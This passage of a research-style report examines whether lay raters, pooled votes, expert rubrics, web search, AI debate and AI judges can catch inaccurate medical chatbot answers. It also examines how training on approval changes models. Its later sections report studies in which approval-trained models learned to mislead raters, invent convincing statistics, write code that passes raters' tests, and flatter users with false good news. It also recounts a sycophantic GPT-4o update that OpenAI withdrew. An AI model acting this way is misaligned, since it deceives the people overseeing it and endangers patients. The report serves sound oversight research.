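People can also rate a model favorably when it hasn't improved their decisions. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although they had chosen the right action no more often. Participants tended to be more confident when they had judged the urgency correctly, so they had some awareness of their mistakes. But a company that looked only at their recommendations would have concluded that GPT-4o had helped.

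## Which aids make lay judgements more accurate?

Lay raters miss many inaccurate answers when they work alone. An organisation could try to improve their accuracy by pooling their verdicts, giving them a physician's checklist, letting them search for sources, or using AI models to debate or grade the answers.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed an experimental design called sandwiching for testing such aids. The AI model sits between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at a task and one more capable. The less capable group gets an aid and tries to match the judgements of the more capable group. In Cotra's main example, GPT-3 could give better health advice than strangers on Reddit because it had been trained on a huge amount of text about symptoms and remedies, but by default it wrote like a random internet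 user. She asked how people who know less than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell whether they had it.

The lay group must not see the experts' verdicts, or the experiment would only measure how well the group copies them. In the comments under the post, Cotra agreed with a commenter that experts should be "completely and totally absent from the training process". In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) likewise bring in the experts only at the end of each cycle, to score the result. They use medical advice as an example, but their experiment was not specifically about medicine.

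In one study, people answered multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects and could chat with an AI model. Four participants averaged 57% alone and 75% with the model, which scored at most 66% by itself. This gain may not carry over to real oversight, because participants saw the correct answer after every question, which real overseers cannot do. The researchers also excluded the participant who did best without help.

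Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that participants were less likely to be right after longer conversations. They suspect that participants mostly relied on their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted the model's answer. That strategy works only if people know things the model doesn't, which few patients do about drug interactions. In a new experiment, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 about hard questions on medicine, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. Their accuracy was 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's first answer.

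### Pooling raters

In Shekar and colleagues' main experiment, a lay rater flagged 13% of the low-accuracy answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones. An obvious way to use several such raters is a majority vote, but it makes the problem worse. With five independent raters, the chance that at least three flag an inaccurate answer is:

10 × 0.13³ × 0.87² + 5 × 0.13⁴ × 0.87 + 0.13⁵ = 0.018

Majority voting therefore catches under 2% of the inaccurate answers. It improves on individual verdicts only when each rater is more likely to be right than wrong, and these raters are wrong about inaccurate answers 87% of the time. A larger panel would be even more likely to outvote the few who noticed the error.

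The flags still contain information, because inaccurate answers get more of them on average. Out of 100 raters, about 13 would flag an inaccurate answer and about 5 an accurate one. A rule that uses this difference does much better than a majority vote:

| Rule for rejecting an answer | Inaccurate answers caught | Accurate answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One rater flags it | 13% | 5% |
| At least 3 of 5 flag it | 1.8% | 0.1% |
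| At least 2 of 5 flag it | 13% | 2% |
| At least 1 of 5 flags it | 50% | 23% |
| At least 9 of 100 flag it | 92% | 6% |

The last row is too optimistic because it assumes that all inaccurate answers are equally easy to spot. Suppose instead that 45% of raters flag an obvious fifth of the inaccurate answers and only 5% flag the rest. The average flag rate for inaccurate answers is still 13%, but the 100 raters now catch only about a quarter of them. Adding raters would not help catch the others, because raters flag them no more often than accurate answers. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, some errors were much easier to spot than others.

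Experiments on other subjects show that pooling judgements can help when individual raters do reasonably well. Bowman and colleagues weighted each person's vote by confidence, which raised the accuracy of the four unaided participants from 57% to 66%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on science and technology in which confidence-weighted groups reached 65% accuracy after reading a debate between AI models. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before it and 62% after.

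Experts have to set the cut-off for pooled ratings. An organisation can interpret nine flags out of 100 only if it knows how many flags accurate answers usually get, so physicians have to grade a sample. If 5% of answers are inaccurate, they would have to grade about 1,000 to find 50 inaccurate ones. They would also need to check the cut-off again whenever the raters, the wording of the question or the chatbot changed. Training raters and defining items precisely can reduce random disagreement, but not shared errors.

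### Rubrics written by experts

With a rubric, an expert does the medical thinking before the lay rater sees the answer. In the simvastatin and clarithromycin example, a pharmacist could write that a good reply tells the man not to take the two drugs together and to stop simvastatin until the antibiotic course ends, and does not say that his usual dose is safe. A lay rater could check all three points by reading the reply. The dangerous reply that could score well on DISCERN would fail all three.

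OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses this approach on a large scale, with an AI model as the checker. OpenAI also released physicians' verdicts on the same criteria, so researchers can test other checkers against them. *MeditronFO* (2026) describes such a test of the AI model Gemma-4-31B. The test used macro F1, which gives equal weight to criteria that an answer meets and criteria it doesn't, and has a perfect score of 1. Gemma scored 0.698 against the physicians' labels, and the physicians scored 0.672 against one another's. HealthBench's original grader, GPT-4.1, scored a similar 0.709. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute that score mainly to disagreement among the physicians, which limits how well any checker can do.

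These results show that applying a rubric doesn't require a medical degree, but they come from software trained on a great deal of medical text. They don't show how well lay people would do. Researchers could use the HealthBench set to test that directly by having lay raters apply the same criteria to the same answers, then comparing their verdicts with the physicians' labels.

*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) describes a small trial outside medicine in which a non-expert applied rubrics to images. This person, a researcher who had not worked with the communities that helped shape the rubrics, sometimes misread them. For example, the researcher took one criterion to forbid all embellishment, which its designers had not intended. A lay rater could easily misread a medical rubric too. If a criterion reads "warns about muscle damage",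 the rater might accept "mild muscle aches are common and harmless", which mentions muscles but reassures the patient instead of warning them.

Narrower criteria may help lay evaluators by leaving less room for mistakes, though the evidence here comes from software. *RubricsTree* (2026) compares two ways for software to grade health assistants. The software's agreement with a panel of experts, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), was 0.291 when it used broad principles and 0.876 when it answered a series of specific yes-or-no questions.

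Rubrics are expensive because experts have to write or approve one for each case. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), a study of AI-written records of medical visits, 20 clinicians spent 919 hours on 3,108 accepted rubrics. That is 17.7 minutes each, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. An AI model wrote rubrics for about two cents each, but an expert would still have to check that they included the right criteria.

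A company can reuse a rubric for every answer to the same question, so the cost is manageable for a fixed set of test questions. Writing rubrics is far less practical for the wide variety of questions that patients type at home. A rubric can also miss errors that its writer didn't foresee. For example, a reply could contain the correct advice to stop simvastatin but also a made-up, dangerous dose of azithromycin. It would meet all three of the pharmacist's points, so a lay rater who checked only those would approve it.

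### Sources and time to search

Raters who can look things up may not need an expert for each question. One search for "simvastatin clarithromycin" could lead the man to the official warning. But annotators in Cecil and Freedman's study missed most errors, even though many were told to consult at least one source.

Even doctors can be misled by an answer that comes with sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 decisions about skin conditions with help from an AI model that cited its sources. The physicians were not told that some of the answers or citations were wrong. The model made them more accurate overall, but they also relied on it when it was wrong. Lay raters know less medicine, so they have fewer ways to notice that a cited passage doesn't settle the question.

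Recchia and colleagues tested more thorough searching. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions each. The questions covered surgery, two areas of law and Lojban, a constructed language. Before answering each question, the freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, which was correct 75% of the time. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes per question searching the web. Across all four subjects, they averaged 74%, no better than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer without searching.

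Searching made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people treated support for any part of the answer as support for its conclusion. This is especially dangerous with long medical answers, because most of their statements are usually true. Someone who looked up four sentences of the longer simvastatin reply might well find them all correct and trust the rest, including the sentence that could injure him.

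Half of the freelancers also got a list of AI-written questions to research. This group averaged 73%, so the list didn't help. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Better questions might have helped, but someone with subject knowledge would probably have to write or select them.

Another ten people searched without seeing an AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Two others scored 50% and 58%. Differences this large over 48 questions are hard to explain by luck alone. Choosing raters who are good at research may therefore help more than giving everyone more time, but finding them requires test questions with answers that experts have verified.

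Searching was also costly. The freelancers earned $17.50 per question, more than half the price of a clinician's rubric, and each new answer to the same question would need another search. Raters would be much faster if a pharmacist told them which claim to check and gave them a table of drug interactions. The pharmacist would then have to keep the table up to date and decide which claims are important enough to check.

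### Debate and critique

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which answer is correct. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend when an equally capable opponent can point out its flaws. They often compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports the test closest to medical advice. Its 68 participants, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged whether claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o, with access to relevant sources, played either the debaters or a single adviser. Debate raised participants' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single adviser lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

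The adviser's small average effect hides two large ones. Combining the published figures for people who initially agreed and disagreed with the adviser gives:

| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser argued for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| Adviser argued for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
| Debate | 63% | 70% |

People followed the adviser towards both right and wrong answers. When a wrong adviser argued against people who were right at first, about half of them changed to the wrong answer.

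If people reacted the same way to an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time, they would be more accurate on average with the adviser than with a debate. Many chatbots probably exceed that accuracy on ordinary health questions. In a related criticism of earlier research, Recchia and colleagues said in 2025 that they knew of no published experiment in which human judges had done better with an oversight method than by simply consulting a modern AI model that chose its own answer.

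But average accuracy is the wrong measure if the purpose is to catch the model's rare mistakes. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are inaccurate and that a lay judge decides correctly after 70% of debates, whichever side is right. The judge would catch 35 of the inaccurate answers, while an unaided rater with a 13% flag rate would catch six or seven. Debate could then help choose which answers to send to a physician, but only 11% of those sent would be inaccurate, because the judge would also reject 285 accurate answers.

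Showing people an argument for each answer may help most when the model is wrong. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5, half of the participants read these arguments before they started chatting. They were not significantly more accurate overall, but they were more accurate on the questions that the model had got wrong. The team had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be replicated.

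Debate had a similar effect in a newer experiment outside medicine. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. These figures may overstate the gain from debate because the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so even people who ignored the debate and answered again at random would have improved. The two groups' final scores differed by about nine points, which could be due to chance.

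People were right more often when they were more confident after the debate. In a larger sample from the same experiments, 61% of all judgements were correct, but among the 28% that people were most confident about, 75% were correct. An organisation could accept these confident judgements and pass the rest to experts, although a quarter of those it accepted would still be wrong.

Critiques are a simpler alternative to debate. An AI model lists possible faults in an answer, so the rater only has to judge specific objections instead of searching for errors. But a critique can persuade the rater that a correct statement is wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) argues that testing whether critiques and debates help people find errors requires answers in which the errors are already marked. Experts have to mark the errors in medical answers, but after that neither method needs an expert for each new answer,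 which is their main advantage over rubrics.

### AI judges

An AI judge grades answers directly, either replacing lay raters or giving them a second opinion. It costs little and fatigue doesn't affect its grades, but they need checking against clinicians' grades. *HealMed* makes this comparison in three languages, with 45 answers in each. The AI judge and the experts scored each answer out of 5 on completeness, safety and three other qualities. The concordance coefficient in the table is similar to an ICC.

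| Language | Scores within one point | Concordance | Experts' average | AI judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 95.6% | 0.77 | 3.84 | 3.85 |
| Chinese | 88.9% | 0.56 | 4.36 | 3.92 |
| Japanese | 64.4% | 0.11 | 4.68 | 3.93 |

The AI judge's ratings agreed well with the experts' in Thai but poorly in Japanese. Its average was almost the same in all three languages, while the experts' averages differed by nearly a full point. The low concordance in Japanese may be due to the experts' ratings rather than a weakness in the AI judge's Japanese. Different experts rated each language, and the Japanese experts may have been more generous. They also gave most answers high marks, which left little variation for the AI judge to match.

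*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) compared how an AI judge and medical experts marked 743 short exam answers as correct or incorrect, with the official answer available. Agreement between the AI judge and the experts (kappa 0.649) was lower than agreement among the experts (0.921), though the second figure comes from a small set of shared questions and excludes one expert whose marks differed from the others'. The AI judge accepted 270 answers and the experts 220. The AI judge relied more than the experts on how closely the wording matched the official answer, and often missed mistakes in the surrounding text. A lay rater with an answer key might well do the same.

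AI judges can also be lenient or strict, and an average can hide which. *MAM-AI* (2026), about an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compares five AI judges with physicians on 6,853 HealthBench judgements. The larger open models marked nearly every criterion as met, so they agreed with physicians when a criterion was met and did badly when it was not. GPT-5 was too strict, and the share of criteria it marked as met was nearly 19 percentage points below the physicians'. A lenient judge would be of little use to a lay rater who already approves most bad answers.

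Agreement between AI judges doesn't show that their ratings are accurate, because they can share an error, as lay raters can. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online consultations, three AI judges from different companies agreed closely (above 0.8 on a measure similar to kappa), but physicians gave the same answers somewhat higher scores.

Panels of AI judges do best when physicians have already decided what to look for. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a panel of ten AI judges agreed almost perfectly with the majority of seven physicians on whether a clinical summary contained specified facts. Panels helped much less with broader questions of quality. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five AI judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and combining the judges helped only slightly.

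Omissions are especially difficult. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI judges of AI-written clinical notes tend to check what is there and overlook what is missing. An AI judge may therefore approve a reply that never mentions dark urine as a warning sign, just as the patient would. The AI judges also struggled to agree on how serious an omission was. Without a rubric, two models from the same family had a kappa of only 0.177 when they graded 171 omissions. With a rubric, two graders from different families reached 0.662.

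*MATRI* (2026), a study of a multilingual assistant for maternal health, also found that the AI judge agreed with experts on medical correctness less than the experts agreed with each other. Both kinds of agreement were low on communication quality, which patients may judge better than either the experts or the AI judge.

AI judges still need experts to write the reference answers or lists of facts, and to check the grades separately for each language and each quality being rated. These checks must be repeated when the judge changes. *MeditronFO* used Gemma-4-31B to grade one model's HealthBench answers, and the scores were 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's on the full test but 6.4 points lower on the part based on physician consensus. A hospital that replaced its AI judge could see its chatbot's score rise or fall even if the medical advice stayed the same.

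## What happens when models are trained or selected on lay ratings?

Training on human preferences, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with comparisons. A model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives every answer a score, and the gap between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the most common version, the Bradley–Terry model:

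chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The developer then tunes the chatbot to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour.

Suppose a chatbot tells one in five people on simvastatin that they can take clarithromycin with it, and tells the rest to stop the statin first. Raters compare the two replies, and 70% prefer the friendly one that lets them carry on as usual. The reward model will then score the dangerous reply about 0.85 points higher. In the idealised case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, tuning changes the odds of the dangerous reply like this:

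new odds = old odds × e^(β × score gap)

Here β is how strongly the tuning favours high scores. The share of dangerous replies rises from 20% to 37% if β is 1, and to 76% if β is 3. If 70% of raters had preferred the correct reply instead, the share would have fallen to 10% with β at 1, or 2% with β at 3. Nothing in the process checks whether the two drugs are safe together, so whether the share rises or falls depends entirely on which reply the raters prefer.

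The final rate also depends on how often the original model gave the dangerous reply. If it did so once in 1,000 conversations, the same raters and a β of 3 would raise the rate to only 1.3%.

A company can also use ratings only to measure a finished model, in which case mistaken ratings would make the score misleading but wouldn't change the model's answers. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* described reported guidance telling contractors not to skip questions outside their expertise, but to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they didn't know. Google replied that the ratings did not directly affect its algorithms, but helped it measure how well its systems worked, including their style and format.

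The distinction between measuring models and training them is less clear in practice, because companies use measurements to decide which version of a model to release. If they base that decision on lay ratings, the ratings affect the answers patients get even if no model is trained on them.

### Picking the best of 16

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest lay rating. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the winner's rating will be about 1.77 standard deviations above average. If accuracy also follows a bell curve and rises with the ratings in a straight line, the expected gain in accuracy is:

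gain in accuracy = gain in rating × correlation between rating and accuracy

The table uses two correlations from the website studies, 0.62 and 0.13. All gains are in standard deviations.

| Answers to choose from | Gain in rating | Gain in accuracy if the correlation is 0.62 | Gain in accuracy if it is 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.1 | 0.23 |
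| 100 | 2.51 | 1.55 | 0.33 |

A developer who looked only at the ratings would see the same improvement with either correlation. But choosing from 100 answers with the weaker correlation improves accuracy less than choosing between two with the stronger one.

The selected answer also has more of anything else raters like. If ratings correlated at 0.6 with how reassuring an answer sounds, the highest-rated of 16 answers would be about 1.06 standard deviations more reassuring than average. If accuracy correlated slightly negatively with the ratings, selection would make the answers less accurate.

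These figures are illustrative, since neither correlation comes from lay ratings of chatbot answers. The correlation of 0.62 is between consumers' DISCERN totals and coverage. The correlation of 0.13 is between website criteria and whether a page contained any false statement, a yes-or-no outcome that doesn't follow a bell curve. A standard deviation here is the spread among answers to one question, so if a model's 16 answers are almost equally accurate, a gain of 1.1 standard deviations may make no difference to a patient.

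Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula that doesn't assume a bell curve. For *N* answers, the change in any feature equals *N* times the covariance between that feature and *U* raised to the power *N* − 1, where *U* is the share of answers that score no higher. The formula gives nearly all the weight to the top-rated answers. With 16 answers, one at the 95th percentile is about 15,000 times as likely to be selected as one at the median. A few appealing but false answers at the top can therefore make selection harmful even when ratings and accuracy are positively correlated overall.

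Training can also weaken the correlation. The model learns to avoid mistakes that raters notice, because these lower its score, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes are ones that raters miss. The model may also learn features that please raters without improving the medical advice, such as a reassuring tone. If these features came to vary twice as much between answers while accuracy varied as much as before, a correlation of 0.62 would fall to 0.37, and the gain from picking the best of 16 answers would drop from 1.1 to 0.65. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less accurate once people optimise for it.

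### When approval becomes the target

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real raters. They trained two small models, one to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and the other to write computer programs. They hired 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to check each answer against the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

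For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The team had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for them, so it rewarded programs that passed two simple tests similar to the students' own checks.

The table shows how many wrong answers the raters caught, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

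| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers caught before training | Caught after training | Rise in approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 59% | 35% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 53% | 30% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 70% | 52% | 14.3 points |

After the models were trained, raters approved more of their answers, although the answers were hardly more often correct. With the first reward model, raters misjudged 58.5% of all the reading answers, which is worse than chance. The raters hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading answers both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it.

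The trained reading model argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. In one case it made up statistics, and a rater cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the students' own tests. In a control run, the team rewarded models for correctness instead of approval. These models became more accurate and misled raters far less often when they were wrong, so the problem was probably the reward rather than the training method.

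The models were small and are now old, neither task was medical, and raters with more time might have caught more errors. But the raters in the reading task had the passage in front of them, whereas a patient reading a chatbot's answer often has nothing to check it against.

### Later experiments

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied an AI assistant that helped shoppers choose a product. They controlled what information the assistant had about the feature each shopper wanted, and compared the model Llama-3-8b before and after training for immediate user satisfaction.

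| What the assistant knew | Said the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the assistant was more helpful when the news was good because it confirmed the feature more often. It also became far more likely to give good news that was false or unsupported. Tests of the model's internal beliefs suggest that its claims depended less on the facts, although it had not become much more confused about them. A medical chatbot with the same fault might tell everyone on a statin to keep taking it with clarithromycin, which is correct for rosuvastatin but dangerous for simvastatin.

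One remedy is to ask for the rating later. In similar shopping experiments, *RLHS* (2025) found that training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but made the assistant less useful. Training on ratings that took simulated consequences into account made it more truthful and useful. This should work best when people soon find out whether the advice was good. For example, a man who took simvastatin with clarithromycin and happened to avoid muscle damage might still rate the chatbot highly a month later.

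Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user expressed a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The correcting answers had the higher average score on most questions, but the agreeing answers did on roughly 30% to 40%. Picking the highest-scoring answer made the model agree with false beliefs more often on the questions where agreeing answers scored higher on average, but less often on the others. Training on human preferences therefore doesn't always encourage flattery.

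They also suggest the bias may be worse when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because that person may believe the mistake in the question. They did not test this, but it is a plausible concern for health chatbots. Someone who writes "I assume I can keep taking my statin" is likely to welcome an answer that agrees.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) examined ratings of a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. Three versions of the model had instructions to be objective, mildly flattering or strongly flattering, and a fourth had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version was still correct at the end on 81.9% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the strongly flattering one. Without this pressure, all four versions did about equally well on a test of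 general knowledge.

The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the version without special instructions averaged 4.41 and 4.26. A developer choosing by these ratings would reject the objective version, even though it best resisted pressure. But extra flattery did not raise ratings above those for the model's ordinary behaviour, so ratings did not simply rise with agreement.

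The study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the accuracy test and the conversations covered different questions. Naveed and Fain also couldn't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of tone. If participants mainly disliked a cold tone, a developer could make the objective version warmer without making it less accurate.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It started withdrawing the update four days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic (too eager to please). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

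The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably made the problem worse. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's account therefore doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

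User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release and went ahead because the user results were positive. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of approval the model had trained on, so a model that had learned to please users would tend to pass.

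In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised changes to training and more ways for users to give feedback. In its longer account, it also committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

### What lay feedback does well

Lay feedback can still be useful. Early language models such as GPT-3 continued a piece of text and often failed to do what the user wanted. Training on people's choices helped turn them into assistants that follow instructions and explain things in plain language. People without medical training can judge both of these qualities.

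OpenAI still describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Real use can also reveal problems that the company's tests miss. A complaint can be a good reason to investigate an answer, even if a thumbs-up is poor evidence that an answer is accurate.

Developers also combine ratings with other signals. In 2025, OpenAI listed among its signals whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. For some tasks, software can check correctness, for example by running tests on a program or verifying a mathematical proof. Wen and colleagues' control run suggests that rewarding checked correctness avoids much of the problem with rewarding approval. Software can't fully check most medical answers, but it can check parts of them, such as the arithmetic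 in a dose or whether a cited paper exists.

### Who rates health answers now?

Developers' recent accounts of their health work emphasise physicians. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) says that more than 260 physicians in 60 countries have reviewed over 700,000 example answers. They assess whether each answer is accurate, clear, complete, suitably cautious and useful, and their feedback becomes rubrics and other evaluation criteria. The post says that this feedback informs how ChatGPT responds, but it does not say how much weight the feedback has in training compared with users' ratings.

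Meta's account is less detailed. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says that the company worked with a team of physicians to improve the model's answers to common health questions. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that more than 1,000 physicians helped Meta compile a clinical dataset for training the model.

Even a large group of physicians can review only a small fraction of what patients read. OpenAI counts billions of health messages a week, so the 700,000 reviews amount to less than 0.1% of one week's messages. To cover more, it uses automated monitors that look for possible factual problems. The share of health responses with at least one flagged problem fell by 71% in two months, although this figure includes only problems the monitors can detect.

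Expert evaluation also depends on which questions the experts see. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) examined 18,707 consumer health questions from six public tests and found four systematic gaps in the tests' coverage. A model could do well on such tests and still fail on questions that patients often ask. Accuracy is only one of the five categories in HealthBench, which also include communication and following instructions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

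Experts can also audit a model's responses in real use. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that, before OpenAI released the product, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations during their clinical work and rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate. If a chatbot for patients had the same 0.4% error rate, and lay raters flagged its responses at the rates found in Shekar and colleagues' GPT-3 experiment, only one in 100 of their flags would be correct.

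### Dividing the work

The evidence supports giving lay raters and experts different jobs. Lay raters can judge whether an answer is clear, fits their circumstances and tells them what to do next. Developers should ask about each of these separately, because a single overall rating would also reward answers that only sound accurate. Developers should also test what some readers understand and decide after reading an answer.

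Experts can write rubrics for the questions that a developer uses repeatedly in training and testing. The result then depends on whether the developer adds the expert and lay scores together or applies the rubric first. Suppose four of 16 replies about simvastatin wrongly say that it is safe with clarithromycin, and lay raters like those four best. Adding the scores could let one of the dangerous replies win if it is popular enough. If the developer first removes every reply that fails a pharmacist's rubric, lay raters can help choose the clearest of the remaining 12. The rubric can still miss an error that the pharmacist didn't foresee, and lay ratings might then favour the reply that contains it.

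Experts therefore also need to audit a random sample of real answers, including ones that users liked. If they check 300 answers and find no dangerous errors, the true rate is probably below 1% (the upper limit of a 95% interval). At a rate just under 1%, a service that handles a billion health messages a week could still give millions of dangerous answers. Larger samples for high-risk subjects, such as drug interactions, would make the audit more useful.

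Before relying on lay ratings to judge accuracy, a developer should test the raters on answers that experts have already checked, measuring how many inaccurate answers they catch and how many accurate ones they wrongly flag. If raters catch about 13% of inaccurate answers, measuring that rate to within five percentage points takes roughly 174 inaccurate answers. If 5% of ordinary answers are inaccurate, experts would have to check about 3,500 to find that many. Deliberately adding errors to answers takes less work, but those errors may be easier to spot than the ones a model makes itself.

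Agreement between raters cannot replace this test, because raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026).

Another possible measure is the share of approved answers that are wrong, which *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) calls false trust. In its experiment, where half of the AI's answers were wrong, false trust was lowest when people saw both the merits and demerits of an answer. But false trust also falls when a model makes fewer errors, so developers still need the catch rate.

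Developers also need to repeat the test after each round of training, using errors from the new model. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, raters caught 59% of the model's wrong answers before training and 35% afterwards. A developer who relied on the first figure would have overestimated how well the raters could check the trained model.
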